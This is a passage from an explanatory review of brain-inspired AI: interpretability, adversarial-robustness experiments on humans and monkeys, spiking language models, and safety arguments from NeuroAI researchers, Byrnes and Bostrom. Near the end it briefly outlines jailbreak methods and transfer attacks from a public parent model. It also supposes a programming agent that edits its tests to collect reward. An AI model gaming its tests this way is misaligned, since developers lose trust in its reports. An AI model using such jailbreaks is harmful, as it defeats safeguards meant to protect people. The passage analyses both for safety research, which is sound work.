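The evidence is strongest for weight-sparse transformers, but they are too inefficient for the most capable systems. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the efficiency of dense models. They suggest using sparse models to find patterns that dense models share, and have begun training sparse models to mirror existing dense ones. Autoencoders already work on large models, but Gao and colleagues note that some of the resulting circuits have thousands of nodes. Others are smaller, but researchers have to work them out separately for each prompt,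 and they don't fully explain the model's attention.

A brain-like layout may still have benefits beyond sparsity. Setting A = 0 in modular training removes the distance penalty and leaves an ordinary sparsity penalty. In a small test, Liu and colleagues found that this produced a sparse network without clear modules and with a higher error than the full method. A more direct test would be to train weight-sparse language models with the distance penalty and count the connections in the resulting circuits, but nobody seems to have done this.

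### More than one sparse description

A network's activity can have several sparse descriptions, so a readable feature may partly reflect the method that found it. Suppose a layer represents colour on one axis and shape on another, and a red square produces the activity (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe this with two features, "red" and "square", each with a strength of 1. It could also use a single "red square" feature that points along the diagonal and has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 2 for the first and about 1.41 for the second. If the autoencoder has enough features, training will favour "red square", even if the network's later layers use colour and shape separately.

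Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, citing work which found that sparse features aren't a unique breakdown of a model's activity. They also cite evidence that individual features vary between autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data, while the broader subspaces they occupy tend to recur. In the example, two autoencoders might differ in their features for "red" and "red square" but still recover the same plane containing colour and shape.

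Weight-sparse models partly avoid the problem because researchers can read the weights the model actually uses without first choosing a dictionary. But the circuit still depends on how researchers remove the other parts, and Gao and colleagues accept that freezing those parts at their average values is an imperfect test. A circuit can be easy to read and give the right answers even if the full model reaches them differently. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori's 2026 essay on the paired story models, raises this possibility.

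Retraining can also produce a different network, as happened in modular training when the starting weights changed slightly. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They recommend treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. For the Dragon Hatchling's currency synapse, that would mean predicting which words in a translation should change when the synapse is altered, altering it during the translation, and checking whether other synapses compensate.

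## Where the comparison with biological brains breaks down

Much of the hope for brain-like AI rests on an argument by analogy. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Brains are robust.
2. This system shares feature F with brains.
3. So F makes this system robust.

The case for copying the brain starts from the assumption that biological perception is robust, which experiments on people and monkeys since 2018 have made less certain than it seems. Writers often treat this assumption as obvious. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) calls biological systems "naturally robust", and Mineault and colleagues attribute human robustness to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. They acknowledge that people are biased and go to war, but list robust perception among the features worth copying.

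### Small changes and human choices

People do well against attacks designed for machines. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people classifying pictures altered with geometric masks stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the networks tested often did much worse even at the easy level. But the researchers chose this attack because it fooled networks, so the test doesn't show how people would fare against an attack aimed at them.

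In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) came closer to such an attack. They altered each picture to fool ten conventional networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual size. 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

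People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same changes flipped upside down, so the loss of image quality wasn't the only cause. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the class that the changes targeted more often than they would have by chance.

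In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the attack raised the error rate of what appear to be the same 38 people by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped version. In a version with no time limit, 50 other people had error rates of 13.5% for cats and 8.9% for dogs. Part of the original effect may therefore come from the changes hiding important details of the picture.

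Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still classify the study's pictures correctly, and offered two explanations. Feedback within the visual system, which has little time to act when a picture appears briefly, may make people robust. Alternatively, people may remain vulnerable, but to different pictures, because attacks built on networks without feedback don't transfer to a brain that is using feedback.

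Veerabadran's team then tried much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with about 390 people in each of three experiments. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. Both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people chose which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they gave the answer the attack favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the team hadn't used to make the pictures gave that answer on 85.3%.

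The bias grew with the perturbation limit and was too consistent to be due to chance. But it appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When they had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even at a limit of 16/255.

Researchers have also tested whether people interpret adversarial images as machines do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. Even strong agreement would not mean that people were fooled, since someone can guess that a machine will label a yellow and black pattern a school bus without seeing a bus.

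### Images that change what people see

Adversarially trained networks are much better than ordinary ones at finding image changes that alter how people categorize a picture. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used both kinds of ResNet-50 to alter photographs of animals. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories. Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect. Under the same limit on the size of the changes, those made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

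The effect was about the same whether people saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds, 800 milliseconds or something in between, so it doesn't depend on brief viewing. However, disrupting people as much as a comparable network took about twice as large a change to the pictures.

The budget in this experiment was large, though. Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes with a Euclidean length of 30, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Each picture had 150,528 values, so this corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value. Changing every value by the usual 8 steps gives a length of only 12.

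A change that large can alter what the picture shows. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Tramèr and others, which found that an attacker with a budget above 20 can change people's answers by pasting in an object. If a photograph of a dog now contains a recognisable frog, "frog" is a sensible answer. Gaziv's team showed, however, that the direction of the change matters, because blending in a real picture of the target class had no such effect at the same size of change. The experiment therefore shows that human perception has much closer boundaries than researchers had assumed, but it is weaker evidence that people make mistakes at those boundaries.

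Similar cases exist within the standard budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes small CIFAR-100 pictures altered by at most 8/255. People overwhelmingly took an altered house for a road, and consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, but its examples undermine the assumption behind robust accuracy. That metric counts any change of answer within the budget as an error, so a classifier that gave the same answers as people would score below 100%.

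### Attacks on monkey neurons

Guo and colleagues attacked the visual system more directly, by recording from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a monkey. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the responses of 21 recording sites, ran PGD on this model, and showed the monkey both the clean and the altered pictures. They then refitted the model to the new responses and repeated the process over six days. For each site they calculated

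sensitivity(ε) = average over images of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here r is the site's response, δ is the change to the picture, and σ is how much the response varies across clean pictures. Dividing by σ puts biological and artificial neurons on the same scale.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, as expected if brains are robust, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. With a budget of 2.5, which typically changes each value by less than two brightness steps, the team could raise a site's response to its least effective kind of picture to the level of its most effective kind. With a budget of 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most effective kind.

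These figures are lower limits for the monkey's neurons, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the artificial units used exact gradients. The model was also still improving, and at the smallest budget the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

People can hardly see changes this small. In a separate test, 50 people compared clean and altered pictures and detected a change of length 1 only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Guo and colleagues call it a paradox that perception seems robust when the neurons behind it are sensitive. They suggest that either perception is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons or in a later area.

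Combining neurons could make a decision more robust than the individual neurons are. If a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons, an attack that moves one of them by 5σ shifts the average by only 0.05σ. To change the decision, an attacker has to move many neurons in a coordinated way, which is a different and possibly harder task. The comparison with adversarially trained networks covers only single units, so its result might not hold for whole decisions.

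Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) took a step towards coordinated attacks in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. In three monkeys, they altered pictures to shift the activity of groups of about ten sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) in a chosen direction, while trying not to shift it in others. The average shift was 2.7σ, about two and a half times the unwanted effect. The altered pictures looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who didn't test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of IT may produce the same percept. If so, the brain tolerates some disturbances without preventing them.

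In an earlier experiment, Yuan, Xiao and Livingstone used a model of face-selective neurons in macaques to modify pictures, including pictures of human faces. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, both monkeys and people responded as the model predicted. Guo and colleagues note that the changes were clearly visible, with lengths between about 21 and 43.

### Why nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain

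A white-box attack needs full knowledge of its target, which nobody has for a human brain, and the brain also changes during the experiment. Estimating one gradient from behaviour alone would mean testing a small change to each of 150,528 colour values. At three seconds per answer, this would take about 125 hours, and a single answer is far too coarse to show the effect of such a change. A search with 5,000 queries, as in one of the Square Attack tests described earlier, would take more than four hours per picture, and the person would soon recognise the picture.

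Researchers therefore attack a model of the brain and hope that the result transfers to the brain itself. A good model doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2025, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey's neurons with units from their own network, so that the only possible source of error was fitting the model to those units. Even when they used as much data for the fitting as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was about five times lower than the model predicted.

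Tests of how well human vision resists adversarial attacks may have the same weakness as early tests of spiking networks, in which attacks often failed because they relied on a poor surrogate gradient. Attacks on human vision also rely on a surrogate, a model of the person, and nobody knows how good the current models are. By the standard applied to artificial networks, the intrinsic robustness of human vision has not been tested.

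There is also a theoretical reason to expect some vulnerability. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and others that any classifier which makes mistakes on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors on a share μ of images, then at least half of the noisy images are within a distance

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23, while the noise itself has a length of about 39. An attacker who knew the right direction would need a change more than 150 times smaller than the noise. Even with one error in a million, d rises only to 0.48.

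The result holds for any classifier, human or artificial, but it may matter less for people. A person's answers vary, so the relevant boundary is where the most common answer changes. Crossing it might raise the chance of a wrong answer only from 49% to 51%, which would hardly count as being fooled. The calculation also concerns pictures that are already noisy.

The lack of direct attacks also makes it harder to compare people with robust networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator and an evolutionary search to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's labels matched people's choices on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures aimed at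 it, which is about chance. The majority view of other people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

But the search had targeted the networks and not the people, so a fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that it had not targeted. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, less often than people agreed with one another (81.3%). Pictures aimed at one particular person might also separate that person from everyone else, but no one can yet make such pictures. Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people.

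### What a spiking network shares with the cortex

A typical network in the robustness tests shares little with brains beyond its use of spikes, although the second step of the argument is that the system shares something with them.

| Feature | Visual cortex | Typical spiking network in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A branching cell with many electrical and chemical processes | One running total with a leak, a threshold and a reset |
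| Time | Continuous activity, with spikes lasting about a millisecond | Often four to eight steps per image |
| Learning | Changes at individual synapses, by rules that are only partly known | Backpropagation with a surrogate gradient, or conversion from a conventional network |
| Feedback | Extensive, both within and between areas | Usually none between layers |
| Cell types | Many, including separate excitatory and inhibitory cells | Usually one, which can excite some units and inhibit others |
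| Eye movements | Several a second, with sharp vision only at the centre | None, with the whole picture equally sharp |
| Experience | Years of moving through a changing three-dimensional world | Tens of thousands to about a million labelled pictures |
| Task | Guiding many kinds of behaviour | Choosing one label |

Most of these networks are conventional designs, such as VGG and ResNet, with spiking units in place of the usual ones. They usually process still images, and over four time steps a unit's spike count can take only five values, from zero to four. Bu's shuffling experiment suggests that they make little use of spike timing and so behave much like conventional networks with rounded values.

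The time scale also differs. A person looks at one spot for about 200 milliseconds before moving their eyes. If four steps represent that look, each step covers 50 milliseconds, long enough for a fast neuron to fire several times. Some earlier networks ran for dozens or hundreds of steps, but the extra steps mostly served to make spike counts more accurate.

These differences from biological brains weaken the evidence both for and against brain-inspired robustness. A spiking ResNet run for four time steps failed under a strong attack, which shows that adding spiking units to a conventional design doesn't make it robust. But we can't infer much from this about a network with cortex-like timing, feedback and learning, because nobody has trained one at that scale and attacked it properly.

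Several of the missing features could plausibly matter more than spikes. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. They add that the eye can't resolve fine detail away from the centre of view, so an attack that relies on such detail near the edge of a picture won't reach the brain. Eye movements bring new parts of the picture into focus, giving the brain several different samples of the same scene.

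Veerabadran and colleagues emphasise experience and task as well as feedback. They cite studies in which artificial networks became more robust when they had larger training sets, learned several tasks at once, received explicit information about depth and separate objects, or had recurrent connections. None of these changes requires spiking neurons. People's robustness might come as much from handling objects in childhood as from any property of neurons.

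### When a shared feature doesn't help

Even if brains are robust and a network shares one of their features, it doesn't follow that the network will be robust, because the brain's robustness could come from something else. Convolutional networks are the clearest counterexample. They copy the visual system's hierarchy of stages and its local connections, yet they were the main type of network fooled by the first adversarial attacks.

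A network that resembles the visual cortex less can be a better guide to what people see. Self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, are less like the cortex than convolutional networks are. But when Veerabadran's team asked people to choose between pictures altered with each type of network, people more often chose the self-attention version as the better example of the target class. The team thinks this is because self-attention networks rely more on shapes and edges.

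*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) provides another counterexample. People recognise objects mainly by detail within a narrow, intermediate range of sizes. Training networks to favour the same range consistently made them less robust to attacks. The researchers also trained networks on pictures in which they had scrambled that range, and found it no more necessary for robustness than the coarsest detail.

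Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, point out that a network may predict neurons' responses to ordinary pictures well without working in the same way. They propose the harder test of whether the network can be used to control the neurons. Dapello's experiments also showed that a network's accuracy in predicting V1 responses didn't determine how well it resisted attacks.

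### Brains are not easy to interpret

Neuroscientists would not accept that brains are easy to understand, so a system's resemblance to a brain is not in itself a reason to expect it to be interpretable. In the mid-2000s, Olshausen and Field estimated that about 85% of what the primary visual cortex (V1) does was still unexplained. They reckoned that researchers had characterised only about 40% of its neurons, partly because electrodes tend to pick up large and active cells, and that models explained perhaps 30% to 40% of the variation in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 16% explained. The estimate is rough and old, and newer models predict V1 better, but many of them are deep networks that need explaining too.

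More data might not solve the problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, and they could check their conclusions because engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked.

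One method was to disable the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Some were essential for only one game. Each of these performed a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the other games didn't need, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Other methods found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, and rhythms like those in brain recordings. None of the methods revealed how the processor was organised. A processor differs from a brain in many ways, so the experiment is mainly a warning about the methods.

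Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to show how disabling part of a brain can mislead researchers about what that part does. Temporarily silencing a certain song region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden loss also disturbs other parts of the circuit, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. In artificial networks, too, later components sometimes compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

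Single neurons in the brain are often hard to label, too. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. Many neurons showed mixed selectivity, responding to combinations such as which picture the monkey had seen and what it had to do next. According to Hu and colleagues, information about the task could still be read from the group without the neurons that were individually selective for it. Neurons with mixed selectivity resemble the polysemantic neurons of artificial networks.

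Mixing can be useful, which makes it harder to design away. Suppose one neuron signals a (the object is red) and another signals b (it is on the left), each as 0 or 1. A third neuron should fire when exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of a and b with a single threshold can do this. But if another neuron fires only when both are true, the sum

a + b − 2ab

is 1 in exactly the right cases. A network that had to keep every neuron pure would need some other way to make that distinction.

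Guo's monkey experiment also casts doubt on labelling neural sites by category. A site that responded most to one category on clean pictures could respond just as strongly to a picture from another category after a barely visible change to that picture. Calling the site a detector for the first category would describe its usual behaviour without explaining what it computes.

The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach, varying the properties of its three model neurons and the strengths of the connections. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm like that of the real animal, some with very different settings. A researcher who saw only the rhythm couldn't tell which version had produced it, and an explanation of one version might not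 apply to another. Similarly, an explanation of an artificial network might not apply to a retrained one.

Engineers have a good reply to much of this because they can do experiments on artificial networks that no neuroscientist can do on a brain. They can record every unit, repeat an input from the same starting state, change a single weight, and make as many copies as they like. Gao and colleagues used this access to trace their bracket-counting circuit and correctly predict when the model would fail. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their processor and it didn't lead them to the right explanation, since researchers still have to think of an explanation before they can use that access to test it thoroughly.

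This access also does not depend on resembling a brain. A conventional network in software provides all of it, which is more than an analogue chip does. Even Lammie's team could only estimate the weights on the chip it had programmed.

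## Spiking language models and the case for brain-inspired AI as a safety measure

Nearly all the robustness experiments so far have used small image classifiers. Safety researchers are most concerned about large language models and the agents built from them, which write software, use tools and act with little supervision. Spiking language models exist, but in the largest ones spikes mainly serve to round numbers. The wider debate about brain-like AI and safety is mostly about how brains learn and what motivates them, rather than spikes.

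### How spikes enter a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. SpikeGPT, the first fully spiking model to generate text, had at most 216 million parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The largest spiking language model so far seems to be SpikingBrain-76B, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 76 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them for each token.

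For *SpikingBrain* (2025), Pan, Feng and colleagues made this model and a smaller one, SpikingBrain-7B, from Qwen2.5-7B, an existing open model. They kept its trained weights but replaced most of its attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on all earlier ones. The replacements need less computation because they use only nearby tokens or compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. For the larger model, they also copied most of the processing blocks 16 times and added a router that sends each token to one copy. They then trained both models on about 150 billion more tokens, roughly 2% of what training from scratch would take.

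Spikes replace the numbers that enter each weight matrix. For a set of activations x, the method sets a threshold and counts how many thresholds fit into each value:

V_th = mean(|x|) / k

s = round(x / V_th)

The constant k sets how fine the counts are. With k = 2, the activations 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 and 2.4 have a mean size of 1, so the threshold is 0.5 and the counts are 0, −1, 2 and 5. A neuron can send a count in binary, using one time step per digit. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the neuron spikes at the first and third steps, and the receiving circuit gives the third-step spike four times the weight of the first.

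On a graphics processor, the model skips the spikes and uses their counts directly, which gives the same answer. This is ordinary quantisation, the rounding engineers use to reduce the computing resources language models need. *QuantaSpike* (2026), which applies spikes to the older OPT and Llama-2 models, describes its method as "spike-driven quantization".

SpikingBrain lacks most of the features that might make a spiking network robust. Its neurons don't leak or fire randomly, and its time steps are only binary digits. Rounding can still absorb a small change, but designers want it to absorb as little as possible because losing detail reduces accuracy. The newer SpikingBrain2.0 has 127 levels on each side of zero. If the largest activation is 2.4, each level is about 0.02 wide, so rounding would not absorb a change of 0.05.

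### Hardware and capability

The SpikingBrain models were trained without neuromorphic chips. The training cluster had 512 Chinese-made accelerator cards, according to *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (赵, 2026). The claimed energy saving of 97.7% compares an average of 1.13 spikes, at 0.03 picojoules each, with one 16-bit multiplication at 1.5 picojoules. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes idealised hardware. The well-known hundredfold speed-up on very long texts comes from more efficient attention, not the spikes, and is partly an extrapolation.

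Yicai Global's *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* overstates how capable the models are. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SpikingBrain-76B scored 73.6%, while the much smaller model it was built from scored 75.3%. SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8%. These scores are for versions without spikes, and adding spikes and rounding the weights lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points for SpikingBrain-7B and 1.7 for SpikingBrain-76B.

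In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer model, Qwen3-4B, into one with 5 billion parameters. Using spikes lowered average accuracy on eight general tests by only 0.4 points. In simulation, a circuit for the spiking multiplications used about half the power of a comparable 8-bit circuit. The table compares the reasoning version of the converted model with that of Qwen3-4B. The last column shows the converted model after further training to imitate the Qwen model's answers.

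| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 | SpikingBrain2.0, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.6% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.1% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 77.4% | 75.6% | 79.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 73.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% |

The converted model kept most of its parent model's knowledge but lost much of its ability to solve hard problems. The team attributes this loss mainly to a lack of difficult training examples. Qwen3-4B is itself a small model, much less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

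A language model has run on hardware designed for spikes, but at a smaller scale. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. It produced 161.8 tokens per second on about 14 watts, not counting the power the chip draws when idle. The team also made spiking models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest of which averaged 70.5% on six tests. The paper gives an average of 80.7% for the conventional Llama-2 of the same size, but the six scores it lists average 73.2%, which makes the gap 2.7 percentage points rather than 10.2.

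Models that build less on an existing model are even weaker. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model scored 38% to 42% on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model that can hold a simple conversation.

The disadvantage may shrink with scale. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) found that the prediction error added by spikes fell from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as training computation rose about thirtyfold. With 0.23 nats of added error, the spiking model typically gives the correct next token about 79% of the probability that its non-spiking counterpart gives it. But the measurements stop at 10¹⁹ operations, a small amount of training by current standards, and the paper leaves open whether the trend continues.

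### Safety tests of spiking language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a spiking language model resists adversarial prompts. The nearest evidence is the simulation, described earlier, of RoBERTa on an analogue chip, but that network had no spikes and only classified pairs of sentences. The first SpikingBrain paper encourages users to add their own safety guardrails and moderation filters. The training data for SpikingBrain2.0 included some safety tasks, but its paper doesn't test what the model learned from them.

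Conversion could make a model less safe. Pan and colleagues found that it badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and that later training only partly restored it. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B scored 81.0% and the converted model scored 68.8%. Conversion might similarly make a model refuse harmful requests less often than its parent does. An attacker could also develop prompts on the parent, whose weights are public, and try them on the converted model, which inherits most of those weights.

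Xu and colleagues did study interpretability. They treated the model as a population of spiking neurons and measured its activity as it read ambiguous and unambiguous text. One of their measures was Shannon entropy, which for a neuron that fires with probability p is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A neuron that fires half the time has an entropy of 1 bit per step, and one that fires 5% of the time has 0.29 bits. The team also measured how unpredictable the activity was over time and how much one signal revealed about another (mutual information). They report that the model encoded information more effectively when the text was unambiguous.

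This gives some information about the model's overall activity but little about how it reaches an answer. A neuron that responds to place names and one that responds to verbs could have the same entropy. Researchers can also calculate these measures from the rounded activations of a conventional model, so the measures don't require spikes. The search for single-concept synapses in the Dragon Hatchling was closer to mechanistic interpretability, but that model passes continuous values rather than spikes.

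### From altered pixels to harmful prompts

Suppose that a spiking language model did turn out to resist small changes to its input. That would give little protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. A robust image classifier satisfies

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A person writing a jailbreak has no such limit. They can invent a story in which the harmful request seems legitimate, pretend to be a safety tester, or split the request into harmless-looking parts. The new prompt may share almost no words with the original request, so the formula doesn't cover it.

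Adversarial images and jailbreaks also exploit different failures. An altered picture of a cat works because the classifier no longer recognises the cat. A jailbreak often works even though the model interprets the request correctly, because it wasn't trained to refuse in that situation. Making the model ignore small changes in its input wouldn't prevent this, and in text it can be harmful. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters and need opposite answers.

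Some attacks on language models resemble attacks on images. An attacker can use gradients to find a string of apparently meaningless tokens that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Spikes might make those gradients less useful, but this would be another case of gradient masking. The attacker could still search by trial and error or use the parent model's gradients. Models that accept images can also be attacked through altered pixels. The version of SpikingBrain2.0 that accepts images uses the same vision encoder as its conventional parent, so spikes don't protect that encoder.

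A model that pursues the wrong goal can fail without an attacker. Suppose developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent might learn to edit the tests, because that earns the same reward with less work. Its input is accurate, and it may interpret the developers' intent correctly. Making its perception more robust would only help it edit the tests more reliably.

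Mineault and colleagues place these problems in separate categories. Robustness means handling unexpected inputs safely, while specification means getting the system to do what people intend. The third category, assurance, includes interpretability, which could help if it revealed that an agent planned to edit the tests. But that would require understanding the agent's plans and motives, which a heat map of important pixels or a record of spikes doesn't provide.

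### The NeuroAI roadmap

Mineault and colleagues argue for studying the brain because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and evolution has shaped human brains to constrain behaviour in ways that make social life possible. If researchers understood those constraints, they might be able to build them into AI. None of the eight proposals in their roadmap depends on neuromorphic chips, and only one would naturally involve spikes.

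| Proposal | Safety aim | Would it need spikes? |
|---|---|---|
| Model sensory systems and copy what makes them robust | Robustness | No |
| Train simulated brains and bodies on recordings of animals | Simulating a mind | No |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | Simulating a mind | Probably, as part of the simulated biology |
| Build better models of human reasoning | Simulating a mind, assurance | No |
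| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | No |
| Train AI on a curriculum that follows evolution | Specification | No |
| Infer what the brain's learning rewards | Specification | No |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance | No |

Neuromorphic chips could make the detailed simulations more efficient, as with the fruit-fly brain on Loihi 2, but ordinary computers can run them too. The roadmap therefore offers little evidence that spiking chips or networks are safer. If spiking classifiers fail under attack, that is equally weak evidence against the roadmap.

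Because humans are not very safe, Mineault and colleagues would copy selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation, instead of a whole mind. But selective copying requires knowing which features matter and whether they work in isolation. They acknowledge in their roadmap that it is very difficult to predict which properties of the brain are critical for safety. Cooperation, for example, probably depends on emotions, upbringing and social consequences as well as on specific neural circuitry.

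Time is another problem, since Mineault and colleagues expect detailed brain simulations to take many years and AI developers are unlikely to wait. This matters less for proposals that apply to existing models, such as using neuroscience methods to study them. Mineault and colleagues also warn in their roadmap that some of this research could increase risks, and they favour projects that improve safety without making AI much more capable.

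### Byrnes on brain-like learning

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that developers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and plans in much the same way as the brain, and that safety researchers should prepare for it. He doesn't assume that such a system would be safe. He defines brain-like AGI by these learning and planning algorithms, so a system wouldn't need spikes to qualify. SpikingBrain, whose weights came from a conventional language model, would not meet his definition.

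Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during a person's life. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, fear of pain and the roots of social instincts, and it supplies the rewards that guide learning. Developers might work out how the cortex learns long before they understand the social instincts, and they would then have to write their own reward function.

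A simple learning rule illustrates the danger:

V ← V + α·(r − V)

V is the system's estimate of how good an action is, r is the reward it receives, and α sets how fast it learns. The rule works equally well whether r rewards kindness or profit. A system could therefore learn and plan like a human without having anything like human compassion. Byrnes proposes working out how social instincts arise in the brain, so that developers could give an AI something similar.

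One reply is that the cortex may not start from such a blank state. If genes build a lot of structure into it, copying its learning rule won't be enough to produce general intelligence, and ability and motive may be less separate. Another is that language models have become very capable in a different way, by learning from human writing. They pick up many human habits and values from it, however unreliably, before any reward-based training.

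Byrnes answered the second point in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of 2025 essays. He expects a later, more brain-like AI to overtake language models, possibly very quickly and with modest computing power. It would learn mainly from rewards and its own planning, so it wouldn't pick up human habits through imitation, and safety methods designed for language models might not work on it. Continued progress in language models makes it less likely that brain-like AI will arrive first. But developers now train language models heavily with rewards too, so part of his concern already applies to them.

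### Bostrom on partial imitation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier warning in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he discussed whole brain emulation, or scanning a particular brain and running a detailed copy on a computer. An emulation might be relatively safe because it would have human motives and behave in ways people already understand. But research towards one could reveal useful principles of the brain long before a complete copy was possible. Developers could combine those principles with ordinary software to make what Bostrom called neuromorphic AI. He used the word more broadly than chip designers do.

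Bostrom worried that such a system wouldn't inherit a whole person's motives, and that its designers might not understand it as well as one they had built from clear principles. Funding brain emulation for safety could therefore lead to something more dangerous than either an emulation or a carefully designed AI.

The comparison with carefully designed AI looks weaker now. Today's leading models are not neuromorphic, but nobody designed their internal workings from clear principles. Bostrom's argument therefore counts against a brain-inspired system only if that system is harder to understand than a conventional language model. Neuroscientists' experience with brains might make such a system easier to understand, although the microprocessor experiment suggests that their methods can mislead.

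His warning still applies to the roadmap, which deliberately recommends partial imitation. Mineault and colleagues hope to avoid the danger by choosing features carefully and studying them with interpretability methods. That is a reasonable safeguard for a research group focused on safety, but once the group publishes a useful principle, others can use it without the same care.

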